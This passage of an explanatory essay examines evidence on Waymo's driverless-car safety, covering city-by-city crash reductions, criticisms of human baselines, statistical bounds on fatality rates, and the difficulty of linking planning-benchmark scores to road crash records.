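IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions that vary by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Another possible reason is that Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with the whole urban area, without weighting for the streets its cars used most.

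Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say it is unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars, and that the result mostly demonstrates automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly address this criticism. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than for all human drivers. Waymo also argues that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes. That would reduce crashes by about 12%, far less than the 82% reported for Waymo's cars.

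Another objection is that empty cars may lower Waymo's injury rate because they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag result therefore answers most of this objection.

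Streetsblog calls the human standard too low, and the average does include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says nobody has good figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive. So the evidence supports saying that these cars crash less than the traffic around them, but it doesn't establish that they drive better than a careful person.

### How many miles the evidence takes

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a certain kind of crash. If such crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none is

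Pr(no crash in n miles) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n, and since ln(0.05) is about −3.0,

upper bound ≈ 3/n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US fatal crash rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would lower the requirement to between 214 and 273 million miles.

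Waymo has now driven about that far, but the calculation assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also a poor standard for a service that has driven mostly on city streets.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would need 44 years to cover the distance. Developers therefore look for other evidence, such as the simulated rare-event estimates described earlier. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in its own simulations and reports that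 its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, so the same method gives an upper bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove 8.6 million miles, and the upper bound of 0.35 is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance and have a 15% chance of none, so the Atlanta result shows very little by itself.

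### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

A fleet's crash rate combines every situation its cars meet:

crash rate = Σ (encounters per mile with situation c) × (crash probability per encounter)

A fleet's crash rate resembles an average loss weighted by how often each condition occurs, so it can stay low even when the worst-case loss is high.

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. A situation that arises once per 100,000 miles would have come up about 1,700 times. If the planner mishandled it every time and one mistake in 1,000 injured someone, that would add about two injury crashes to a total of roughly 114, which varies by about 11 through chance alone. Even if one mistake in 100 injured someone, the 17 extra crashes would only lower the reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers from 82% to 80%.

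Waymo reported no injuries in the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, so they would not raise an injury rate. They also happened on freeways, which the comparison with human drivers excludes. A crash rate also does not measure the harm when stopped robotaxis block a street, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. Phil Koopman argues in Infobae that combined safety figures can serve as public relations, playing down unusual failures and traffic jams.

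Counting encounters is more informative than counting miles. If cars illegally passed 1,700 stopped school buses without hitting anyone, the 3/n upper bound on the chance of hitting a child would be 3/1,700, or about one in 570 passes. That record therefore couldn't rule out a risk that nobody would accept.

### New software and new cities

The 3/n bound assumes a constant rate, but Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases. The company correctly explains that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. However, a combined rate changes slowly when safety worsens, and the faulty school-bus release was in wide use for only nine weeks. If a fleet had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over its first 250 million miles, and a faulty release tripled that to 1.8 over the next 20 million, the overall rate would rise only to 0.69.

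Strictly speaking, each software release needs its own evidence. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, it would take about four weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that a new release has a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for deaths would take more than 16 months, and Waymo would almost certainly have changed the software by then.

A new city changes how often the cars encounter each situation and may add new ones. Waymo (2025) initially left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles there. Early results can also mislead. In a small sample from Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers. Waymo's newer data show 84% fewer injury crashes there, though the two studies count different kinds of crash. None of the five areas gets much snow, so neither the robotaxi figures nor the human figures cover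 driving in snow.

Waymo also chooses when its cars drive. When it pauses service during a flood, its cars add no miles in those conditions, while the human crash rates still include people who drove through storms. This probably has a small effect on the totals, but it means the crash record provides no evidence of how the planner handles floods.

### Comparing companies

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. This can show which types make up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, but not how often the fleet crashes. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected for human drivers. Waymo's rate for these collisions is still about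 half the human rate, and their share is high because its rate for other injury crashes is even further below the human rate.

The robotaxi probably did not cause most of those collisions. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. Unnecessary braking could still be causing some of the crashes in which other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars, since nobody knows how much rarer these would be without it.

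Disengagement counts, which California has collected from companies testing with a human behind the wheel, are even harder to compare. A disengagement occurs when the test driver takes over or the system hands back control. Suppose two companies each test identical software for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever the car hesitates, which happens 100 times. The other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, which happens five times. The first company appears 20 times worse, although its planner is the same and its testing is probably safer. A company can also lower its count by testing on easier roads, and driver takeovers can't be counted in a fleet without drivers.

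*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes regulatory monitoring as a way to see what happens in operation, and studies that account for mileage as stronger evidence for comparisons. Those studies still depend on comparing driving on similar roads and in similar conditions.

### Benchmark scores and road records

None of the driving-benchmark studies discussed earlier compares a planner's score with its crash record on public roads. They mostly rank research planners such as PDM-Closed and CaRL, which have no robotaxi fleet, while Waymo's safety page includes no nuPlan or Bench2Drive scores. The correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive is between two simulated tests, so we can't infer from it whether a planner that gains ten points will crash less on the road.

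To compare planning benchmark scores with road records, researchers would need several fixed software versions, each with its own score and record. They would have to divide the miles in each record by location, road type and weather, and count how often the cars met situations such as closed lanes. They would also have to separate planning failures from perception failures, because most of these benchmarks give the planner a clean list of objects.

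Injury crashes are too rare to reveal small differences in safety between versions of a driving system. Suppose one version has Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and another has a rate 20% higher. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version would have to drive about 640 million miles, more than twice the total Waymo has driven. If the second version's rate were twice as high as the first's, 35 million miles each would be enough.

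The study would be practical if it counted more frequent mistakes, such as entering a closed lane. If one version wrongly entered 1% of the closed lanes it met and another entered 2%, about 2,300 closures per version would be enough to detect the difference. A company could record these encounters on the road and compare each version's failure rate with its score on simulated roadworks.
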